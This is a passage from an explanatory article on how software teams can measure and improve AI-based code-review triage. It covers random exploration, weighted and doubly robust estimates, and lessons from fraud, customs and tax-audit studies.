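
A team can combine the weighted sample with a model's predictions. Let *m*(*X*ᵢ) be the predicted chance that a reviewer would find a defect in change *i*. The *doubly robust estimator* of the total is:

Σ [*m*(*X*ᵢ) + (*D*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) × (*Y*ᵢ − *m*(*X*ᵢ))]

The first term adds up the predictions for all changes. The second uses the reviewed changes to correct that total. Suppose a model predicts 100 detectable defects among the 9,000 unflagged changes and 2.6 among the 180 the team sampled, and reviewers find three in the sample. The estimate is 100 + 50 × (3 − 2.6), or 120. It is lower than the simple estimate of 150 because, according to the model, the sampled changes were riskier than average.

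Dudík and colleagues show that the bias of this estimator depends on the product of the error in the predictions and the error in the probabilities, so the bias is zero if either error is zero. If the team recorded the true probabilities and fitted the model to other data, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. Better predictions then only make the estimate less variable.

Dudík and colleagues took nine public datasets in which the right answer for every case was known, hid most of the answers, and estimated a classifier's error rate from the rest. Over 500 repetitions, estimates based only on a model's predictions were badly biased. Weighting and the doubly robust method both gave unbiased estimates, and the doubly robust estimates varied less.

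Code triage would probably gain less, because defects in unflagged changes are rare. If every unflagged change had the same 1.8% risk, even a model that predicted that risk exactly would reduce the variance by less than 2%, by Dudík and colleagues' formula. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from which changes turn out to be defective, and the model can't predict that. The gain would be much larger if a model could pick out a few hundred unflagged changes that each had a 50% chance of being defective, but a team with such a model should send those changes to review.

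The method can also be used when nobody recorded the probabilities. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) proposes a version that estimates them from the data, and proves that it converges on the right answer if either the estimated probabilities or the predictions come from a correct model. The team then has to assume that at least one of the two models is correct, which it could have avoided by recording the probability for each change.

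The weights matter less for training a new score than for evaluating one. Among changes with identical features, the reviewed ones have the same defect rate as the unreviewed ones, so a sufficiently flexible model can learn that rate without the weights. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, trained small language models on simulated feedback that revealed only whether the chosen answer was right. The system choosing the answers did so uniformly at random 10% of the time, so every answer had some chance of being chosen. Adding weights to the training did not improve the results.

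### Overrides and what to record

People sometimes change the route after the random draw. At Meta, an engineer whose change RADAR has cleared can still wait for a human reviewer or send it back for review, according to Adams and colleagues. Suppose the invented team's engineers request reviews of 100 unflagged changes that worry them, and the reviewers find 20 defects. If the log records only that these changes had a 2% routing probability and went to review, each defect will count as 50, adding 1,000 defects to the estimate.

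Agarwal and colleagues encountered the same problem at the news site MSN, where editors sometimes fixed a story in place during breaking news, overriding the system's choice. They warn that companies commonly log what finally happened instead of what the algorithm chose. A triage log should contain both, along with the score, the routing probability and the result of the random draw. The team can then base its estimate only on the changes that the draw selected. It must also ensure that all of those changes are reviewed, because authors in a hurry may merge some of them first, and those may not be typical.

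If a team saves the random seed, the number that determines the draw, anyone can repeat the draw later and confirm that nobody picked the changes by hand. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), which tests whether coding agents follow a project's rules, used a script with a recorded seed to draw 150 of its 823 automated checks for an audit. Two engineers who had not worked on any of the checks examined the sample independently. The sample deliberately included extra checks from small projects, so the researchers weighted the results by each project's share of the total. A team could use the same approach to sample a small but important part of its code more heavily.

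### Letting blocked payments through

Payment companies have used random routing to measure fraud models. Stripe, an online payment processor, scores each payment for fraud risk and blocks those that score too high, so it never learns whether the blocked payments were fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, explains how this harms later models. In his example, engineers train a fraud model that works well. A year later they train another in the same way, and it does much worse because the first model has been blocking the fraud that the second needed to learn from.

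Stripe's solution was to let a small share of high-scoring payments through. Manapat first describes a simple version, using made-up figures. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the threshold, and the company lets a random 5% of them through. Of those 5,000 payments, 4,000 prove fraudulent. Each gets a weight of 20, because 1 in 20 was let through, so the company estimates that the model flags 80,000 fraudulent payments. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold, so the model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. The company trains the next model with the same weights.

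The randomly selected payments are much more informative than a random sample of unflagged code. Only about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent overall, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, but the company draws its sample from the side of the threshold where fraud is concentrated. In Manapat's example, 80% of the sampled payments are fraudulent, so a few thousand give a precise estimate. A software team looking for missed defects has to sample unflagged code, where defects are scarce.

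Releasing a uniform 5% wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore made the chance of release highest just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and lower as the score rises. Manapat compares this to having a monthly budget, such as $10,000, to spend on fraud for the sake of measurement.

When Manapat and his colleagues monitored the model over a rolling 90-day period, its measured performance jumped whenever a payment with a low probability of release entered or left the period. If the company releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment has a weight of 10,000. A code team would have the same problem if it reviewed one in 1,000 of its safest-looking changes, since a single defect would add 1,000 to the estimate.

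One remedy is to limit the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias. The Bing researchers discarded cases with very large weights and calculated how far this could have shifted the result. They reported this possible shift separately from the error due to sample size, so they could tell whether to collect more data or to randomise more widely. *Beyond IPS* (2026) tested caps of 10, 20 and 100 in a simulated advertising system and found almost the same accuracy with each. Where overlap was limited, all three reduced the average error by 4 to 8 percentage points compared with using no weights. A team that samples at 2% uses weights of 50, so a cap of 10 would cut its estimate by 80%. The team would do better to choose a higher minimum probability in advance.

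Manapat also warns against treating related payments as separate. A fraudster whose card fails will often try again, so Stripe had to consider allowing or blocking the whole session. Code changes can be related too. If a reviewer finds a fault in one of ten similar changes by the same author, the author will probably fix the other nine, which then no longer show what happens without review. The team should send all ten to review or none, although this leaves fewer independent draws and makes its estimates less precise.

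### Skipping review of high-scored changes

Stripe's experiment lets through cases that the model rates as dangerous, whereas reviewing a sample of unflagged changes only adds scrutiny. The extra reviews take time and reveal what triage misses, but they don't measure how much good it does to review flagged changes. A reviewer may find a defect that a test would have caught the next day, or one that would never have caused a failure. To learn how many failures review prevents among high-scored changes, the team would have to merge some of them without review and compare the results.

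Suppose the invented team did this with a random 5% of its flagged changes, or 50 a month. About 15 would be defective, and reviewers would have caught 12 of those. Over a year, the team would trace failures to about 27 of the 600 skipped changes, a rate of 4.5%, compared with 0.9% of the changes that people reviewed. The difference of 3.6 percentage points would be a direct estimate of how much review lowers that rate, but the team would have let 144 more defects into production to get the estimate.

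There seems to be little evidence of this kind for code. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the value of the reviews that RADAR replaced. Meta's randomised trial for risky changes added a reviewer rather than removing one. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) tested AI review on 12 software issues. In the 40 completed runs, the AI's review and revisions never changed whether the code passed hidden tests. According to the paper, this is not evidence about human review, which would need a new trial with a group of human-reviewed changes and direct measurements of time, defects and repairs.

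A payment company can roughly cap its loss by limiting the value of the payments it lets through, but a software team can't, because one bad change may take down an entire service. The team could reduce the risk by skipping review only for changes just above the threshold, as Stripe's falling probabilities suggest, though the result would then apply only to those changes.

A team could also delay the review instead of omitting it, as RADAR does for some human-written changes. It could randomly assign some moderately risky changes to delayed review, release them to a small part of the system first, and record which faults appeared before the reviewer found them. This would limit the damage, but it would not measure the benefit of review for defects that take months to cause a failure.

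A safer method is to keep reviewing every flagged change and also test the version first submitted for review. If the tests catch 150 of the 240 defects that reviewers find, review can be credited with at most the other 90. Engineers could then judge how many of those 90 would have caused a real failure, much as Meta's experts judged whether a reviewer would have caught each of RADAR's incidents. Nobody would be exposed to the faulty code, but the estimate would depend on the engineers' opinions and on how closely the test environment resembled production.

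## Choosing which low-scored changes to explore

A 2% random sample of the invented team's unflagged changes takes 180 reviews a month and finds about three defects. Over time that is enough to estimate how much triage misses, but three new examples a month will hardly improve the next model. A team that wants a more accurate score may prefer to pick the low-scored changes it can learn most from. *Exploration* means reviewing some low-scored changes to learn from them, and *exploitation* means reviewing changes that already look risky. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes the same conflict among fraud investigators, who have limited time and whose most suspicious cases are often not the most informative.

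### Apple tasting

This problem is known as apple tasting, after a paper that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long published in 2000. *Online Learning with Uncertain Feedback Graphs* (2021) describes someone who sorts apples, discarding some and sending the rest to market, and tastes only those about to be discarded. The sorter loses one point for each good apple discarded and each rotten one sent to market, but never finds out about the rotten ones that went to market. In code triage, tasting corresponds to reviewing a change, and sending an apple to market corresponds to merging a change unread. Unlike a good apple that is tasted, a clean change isn't discarded after review, but the reviewer has still spent time on it.

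Theorists judge a sorting method by its *regret*, which is how many more mistakes it makes than the best single rule in a fixed set, chosen with hindsight. *Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a set of rules learnable if some method's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of cases, whatever cases arrive. The expected number of extra mistakes per case then shrinks towards zero.

*Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) classes the problem as "easy" because the best possible method's worst-case regret grows only with the square root of the number of cases. A hundred times as many apples leads to about ten times as much regret, so the regret per apple falls to about a tenth. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) gives the same square-root growth for learners who see the truth about every case. Learners who taste only the discarded apples have more regret, but they can still learn.

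A purely greedy rule has no such guarantee. Suppose a kind of change is worth reviewing if at least 10% of those changes are defective, and the true rate is 20%. The team reviews five and then continues only if the recorded rate is above 10%. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five are clean. If so, the team stops reviewing this kind of change for good, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of later changes of this kind.

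Bartók and Szepesvári proved in 2012 that a method based on *upper confidence bounds* achieves the square-root rate. The method scores each kind of change by the highest defect rate consistent with the evidence. After five clean reviews, a 95% upper bound on the rate is 45%, so the team keeps reading. The bound falls below 10% only after 29 clean reviews in a row, and the chance of that is about 0.15% if the true rate is 20%. Methods of this type usually require stronger evidence as cases accumulate, which reduces that risk further.

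The guarantee is weaker for code because it assumes that a sorter can taste as many apples as necessary and that tasting reveals whether an apple is bad. A team has a fixed number of reviews, and reviewers miss defects. The best single rule may also be poor if the code changes a lot over the years. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) is closer to triage in one respect, because its learner chooses which item in a batch to judge next, as a team could with a day's queue of changes.

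### Fixed thresholds and exploring ones

Ensign and colleagues, who built the urn model of policing, also applied apple tasting to decisions with limited feedback and concluded that the best decisions should involve chance. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) argued more broadly against fixed thresholds in lending and criminal justice.

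Kilbertus and colleagues' main negative result concerns training methods that alter a model only where it makes errors on the training data. In code review, suppose the first threshold flags too few changes, and the model is right about every change it flags. Training then has no errors to correct, so the next version flags nothing that the first would have let through. They prove that such a sequence of versions never reaches the best rule, even when that rule is itself a fixed threshold. The proof does not strictly cover a team that always flags the riskiest 10%, since another change must enter the top tenth whenever one drops out. But the team still has no labels showing which one should enter.

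They illustrated the problem with a simulated bank that needs 70% of its loans to be repaid. The bank first lends only to people above some credit score, on a scale from 300 to 820, then fits a model to 10,000 sampled scores and the repayments it has observed. Starting cut-offs of 650 or more produced models that were useless for lending, however much data the bank collected. Lower cut-offs could give nearly ideal decisions.

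Their remedy is an *exploring policy*, a decision rule that guarantees overlap. One version accepts everyone above the threshold and others with a probability that falls smoothly as the score drops. In code triage, an unflagged change would be reviewed with probability 1/(1 + e^*d*), where *d* is its distance below the threshold on the model's internal scale. That probability is 50% at the threshold, 12% at a distance of 2, 1.8% at 4 and 0.25% at 6. Even the safest-looking changes would have a very small chance of review.

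Kilbertus and colleagues tried this on records of whether people in Broward County, Florida, were rearrested within two years. Fixed thresholds did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of 200 rounds, the exploring policies had the higher total benefit, even including their early losses from exploring. The researchers treated the records as complete, although they acknowledge that selective labels had probably affected these records too.

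The worst-case training that Valdrighi and colleagues proposed in 2026 needs no exploration, but only a review can show whether unread changes are defective.

### Four ways to spend 180 reviews

Suppose the invented team's 200 unflagged defects are distributed as in the first two rows below. Changes just below the threshold are fairly risky, as their scores indicate. Configuration edits are riskier, but every version of the model rates them as very safe. A new coding agent has started submitting changes, and different versions of the model give them different scores. The other rows show how many defects the team would find on average in a month if reviewers catch 80% of the defects in the changes they read.

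| | Just below the threshold | Configuration edits | New coding agent | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged changes | 900 | 300 | 100 | 7,700 | 9,000 |
| Defective | 72 | 45 | 15 | 68 | 200 |
| Found by a uniform random sample | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Found by sampling just below the threshold | 11.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.5 |
| Found by reviewing what the models disagree on | 5.1 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 17.1 |
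| Found by quotas of 60 for configuration, 60 for the agent and 60 for the rest | 0.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 15.2 |

Uniform random exploration can eventually find any blind spot, because it does not depend on anyone's idea of where the defects are, but it finds small ones very slowly. If engineers submit 20 changes of some kind each month and 10% are defective, a 2% sample will take about 31 months on average to produce its first finding.

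Exploring near the threshold finds more defects and shows whether the threshold is too high. It works well when the score ranks changes roughly in order of risk. If a dangerous kind of change is ranked at the bottom, reviewing changes just below the threshold will never reveal it. The sloping probabilities of Kilbertus and colleagues help only a little, since a configuration edit at a distance of 6 from the threshold has a 1 in 400 chance of being reviewed.

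*Uncertainty sampling* sends people the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. A team can measure uncertainty by how close a score is to 50%, or by how much several models' scores differ. The table uses the second measure. The fifth row has the highest total because the models' scores differ on the new agent's changes, and the team reads all 100 of them. The remaining 80 reviews go to changes just below the threshold.

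But uncertainty sampling misses confident errors, which matter most for a blind spot. In Valdrighi and colleagues' example, it would skip the small edits that the retrained model confidently rated as safe, although all were defective. Several models trained on the same records will often agree on such an error, because they all learned from the same unread changes that the team counted as clean. Their agreement about configuration edits is therefore weak evidence that the edits are safe.

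*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) cites research that similarly found that uncertainty sampling adapted well to new patterns close to those a model had already learned, while random sampling did better with more distant ones. The paper also warns that purely random selection would detect very little fraud.

Quotas reserve some reviews for each area of code or type of author, whatever the score. They can uncover a confident error, as they do with the configuration edits, but only in a category that somebody thought to define. I chose the quotas in the table knowing where the defects were. If the dangerous changes were edits to time-zone code scattered across every area, quotas by area would do little better than a random sample. The review budget also limits the number of categories. At five reviews each, 36 categories would use up all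 180 reviews.

Software can also form the groups. *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* used a regression tree to group card transactions with similar expected rewards, then a bandit algorithm to divide investigations between exploring and exploiting those groups. This method caught more fraud over time than frequently used offline models, particularly when simulated fraudsters changed their behaviour. In code review, however, a tree that groups changes by expected reward could place the configuration edits with the safest changes until someone reads a few of them.

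### Customs inspections with a tenth set aside

Customs officers inspect some arriving shipments, and the results are used to train the model that picks the next ones to inspect. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) tested rules for selecting shipments on several years of import records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Officers there had inspected nearly every shipment, so the researchers knew what each rule would have missed.

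The simulation started with a month of labelled records and cut the inspection rate in weekly steps from 100% to 10%. Each week, the researchers retrained the model on the goods it had selected so far. One version always inspected the most suspicious 10%. The others used a tenth of their inspections for exploration. The table shows the extra tax each version collected as a share of the most that could have been collected at a 10% inspection rate.

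| Use of the last tenth of inspections | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the most suspicious goods | 59.6% | 83.2% | 15.6% |
| Random goods | 61.5% | 84.0% | 56.7% |
| Uncertain and varied goods | 61.8% | 84.5% | 57.7% |
| The same, favouring high expected revenue | 61.3% | 84.6% | 57.6% |

In country T, exploration more than tripled the revenue. The random inspections covered only 1% of all goods, too few to bring in that much tax directly, so most of the gain must have come from what the model learned. Trade there was changing quickly, and for one group of products the main source country changed within two years.

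Exploring at all mattered much more than how the officers chose which goods to explore. The more sophisticated rules beat random selection by at most a point. Their advantage was far larger when exploration took up the whole budget. In country T, they then scored 42.3% and 49.5%, against 11.1% for random selection. When nine-tenths of inspections already go to suspicious goods, a small random share seems to provide most of the information the model lacks.

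Kim and colleagues tried to guard against overconfidence by giving each shipment an uncertainty weight of 1 − 1.8 × |*s* − 0.5|, where *s* is the model's fraud score. The weight is 1 at a score of 50% and never falls below 0.1. But their selection rule multiplies this weight by another measure that also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Other things being equal, a shipment scored at 1% gets about 1/400 of the value of one scored at 50%, so confident errors are still unlikely to be selected.

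A later study, *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), tested exploration shares from 0% to 100% in four countries, using a simpler model and random exploration. The best share was 20% in country C, 10% in country T, and 0% in countries M and N.

The results for country T are the clearest example here of a greedy rule that failed on real records. Mai and colleagues measured precision as a fraction of the highest achievable value. In the last six months, the greedy rule scored 0.096, slightly worse than the 0.100 for inspecting goods at random. Using 10% of inspections for exploration raised the score to 0.447. In country C, the greedy rule did better until 2018 and exploration did better after that, so a short trial there would have led officials to reject exploration.

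The two studies' results differ on whether exploration helps or hurts for countries M and N. Their models also differed, as did their inspection rates for country M. Kim and colleagues found small effects for these countries, so exploration may not matter much where patterns are stable.

Officials do not know in advance which kind of country they are in, so Mai and colleagues built ADAPT, which adjusts the exploration share each week. It measures how much incoming goods differ from those of the previous four weeks and explores more when the difference is large. It then uses recent precision to choose a share within 25 percentage points of that measurement. In country T, ADAPT collected 13.2% of the possible revenue from importers new to the records, compared with 1.1% for the greedy rule. It performed almost as well there as the best fixed share, but it also explored in countries that did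 not need it. Its average precision was about 10% lower in country M and 4% lower in country N than with no exploration.

A measure like this can miss an important kind of change. The measure would rise if a new coding agent submitted edits that look different. But if a server upgrade makes an old type of configuration edit dangerous, the edits look the same as before. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) says that such shifts in the relation between features and outcomes can hardly be detected without any labels. It describes a proposal by Krawczyk and colleagues to look for rising error rates in the few labels that exploration brings in.

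Precision alone is also a poor signal for when to explore. *FunnelAL* (2026), a method for finding examples of one rare class, exploits until its average precision over the last three batches falls below 70%, then mixes in exploration. That works when falling precision means the familiar examples have run out. But a triage score can stay precise on familiar defects for years while missing an unfamiliar kind, so a team using this rule would never start exploring.

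### Tax audits that must also estimate the total

The US Internal Revenue Service uses risk-based audits to find under-reported tax and a separate set of roughly 15,000 random audits a year to estimate how much tax goes unreported nationwide. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both.

The simulation used random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a miniature population of taxpayers. Each simulated year, a method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and got the results a year later. The choices in the first two years were random. Each method ran on 20 different subsets of the data.

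| Method | Tax found over the period | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| Greedy, with a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |

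*Adaptive bin sampling*, the paper's own method, sorts returns into groups by predicted adjustment and draws more often from the groups with higher predictions. Every return still has a known chance of selection, so the results can be weighted to represent all taxpayers.

The greedy method found the most tax. The differences between the first three methods are within the margin of error, but there is no sign that exploration increased revenue, which is evidence that exploration doesn't always pay for itself. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the greedy method explored by accident, because its predictions were noisy and the taxpayers changed every year. It also started with two years of random audits, much as a software team could start with its records from before triage. The researchers warn that greedy selection may explore too little in a larger population.

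Removing the bias made each estimate less reliable. Combining bias and spread in the usual way gives a typical error of about 19% for the greedy method and 31% for adaptive bin sampling. The greedy method with a tenth chosen at random has the lowest error, about 10%, although its bias is not guaranteed to stay small. The tax agency needs an unbiased estimate as a matter of policy, but a software team that only wants to know whether triage is getting worse might reasonably prefer the steadier one, if it checks the bias from time to time.

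Henderson and colleagues also tried an optimistic method, which favours returns whose adjustment could be large given the model's uncertainty. It selected people with high incomes for audit more often than the greedy method did, but the audits didn't find more tax. The model's errors were larger for high incomes, perhaps because those returns are inherently harder to predict. Choosing code changes by uncertainty can lead to the same problem, where reviewers keep being assigned experimental features whose outcomes no model could predict.

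The invented team could copy adaptive bin sampling by giving the 450 highest-scoring unflagged changes a 20% chance of review and the other 8,550 a 1% chance. That takes about 176 reviews a month. About half of them go to the higher-scoring group, where defects are more common, and the team can still estimate the total because it knows each change's chance of review. The estimate would be noisy, as Stripe's was, because each defect found in the lower-scoring group would count as 100.

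### Complete labels at intervals

Automated testing offers another way to learn what a selection rule misses. If running every test on each change would take too long, a team can use a model to choose which tests to run, and still run the full set every night. When a test that the model left out during the day fails at night, the team can learn from the model's mistake. The team gets labels for every test without having to decide which ones to explore, although the full run still misses faults that no test covers.

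Review takes too much time for this to work every night, but a team could occasionally read everything. The invented team merges about 450 unflagged changes per working day. Reading all of them on one randomly chosen day every two and a half months would take as much reviewing as the 2% sample. Kilbertus and colleagues note that an exploring policy does not strictly need a random draw for each case and could, for example, accept every *n*th one.

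Reviewing every change from a single day lets reviewers see related changes together, so they may notice a fault that only appears when two of them combine. But changes from the same day resemble each other. If a bot submits 200 nearly identical edits that day, the team learns mostly about one script. The team will also probably miss anything that happens only at the end of a quarter. Reviewing changes scattered across many days covers more kinds of change for the same effort.

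### Exploration or better incident tracing

An engineering manager may object that exploration wastes the time of overloaded reviewers. For uniform sampling of code changes, this is largely true if the aim is to catch defects. Reviewers find three defects a month in the random sample, but they would have caught about 14 in the reviews it displaces. With well-chosen quotas they would find 15, which makes up for the loss.

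Once the team knows that 15% of configuration edits are defective, it can move 200 reviews each month to them from the lowest-scoring flagged changes, of which 10% are defective. It would then catch about eight more defects a month. This gain is modest, but it would be larger for a group of low-scored changes with a higher defect rate.

Exploration would probably find bad cases less often in code review than it did in customs and tax. Between 1.6% and 8.2% of the customs declarations were fraudulent, and nearly half of the random tax audits found something. When bad cases are much rarer, most of what exploration finds is clean. *Active learning for skewed data set* addresses this problem for offensive web content, where harmless examples outnumber offensive ones by orders of magnitude. According to Kim and colleagues, that paper found that adding simple exploration improved a method that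 otherwise picked borderline cases. Exploration can help even when bad cases are scarce, but the invented team would still wait years for a single example of a defect severe enough to cause an outage.

By then the code and its authors may have changed. A finding about last year's version of a coding agent is weak evidence about this year's. This is a reason to keep exploring at a low rate instead of exploring only once, as the fixed-prediction remedy for software testing does. It is also a reason to move quotas towards whatever is new, such as a recently admitted runbook, because the old records contain the least information about it.

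The same hours might be better spent tracing more production failures. If a review takes 20 minutes, 180 reviews take 60 hours. Random exploration then takes about 19 hours for each defect found, and the quotas take about four. If engineers doubled the share of production defects they trace from 15% to 30%, they would learn of another 30 defects in unflagged changes each month. Tracing is the more efficient source of labels if each of those defects takes less than four hours to investigate.

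But traced defects have already caused harm, they arrive up to three months late, and few of them come from code that fails silently. A team with poor incident records should probably improve those first, and explore only the parts of the code where a fault would go unnoticed.
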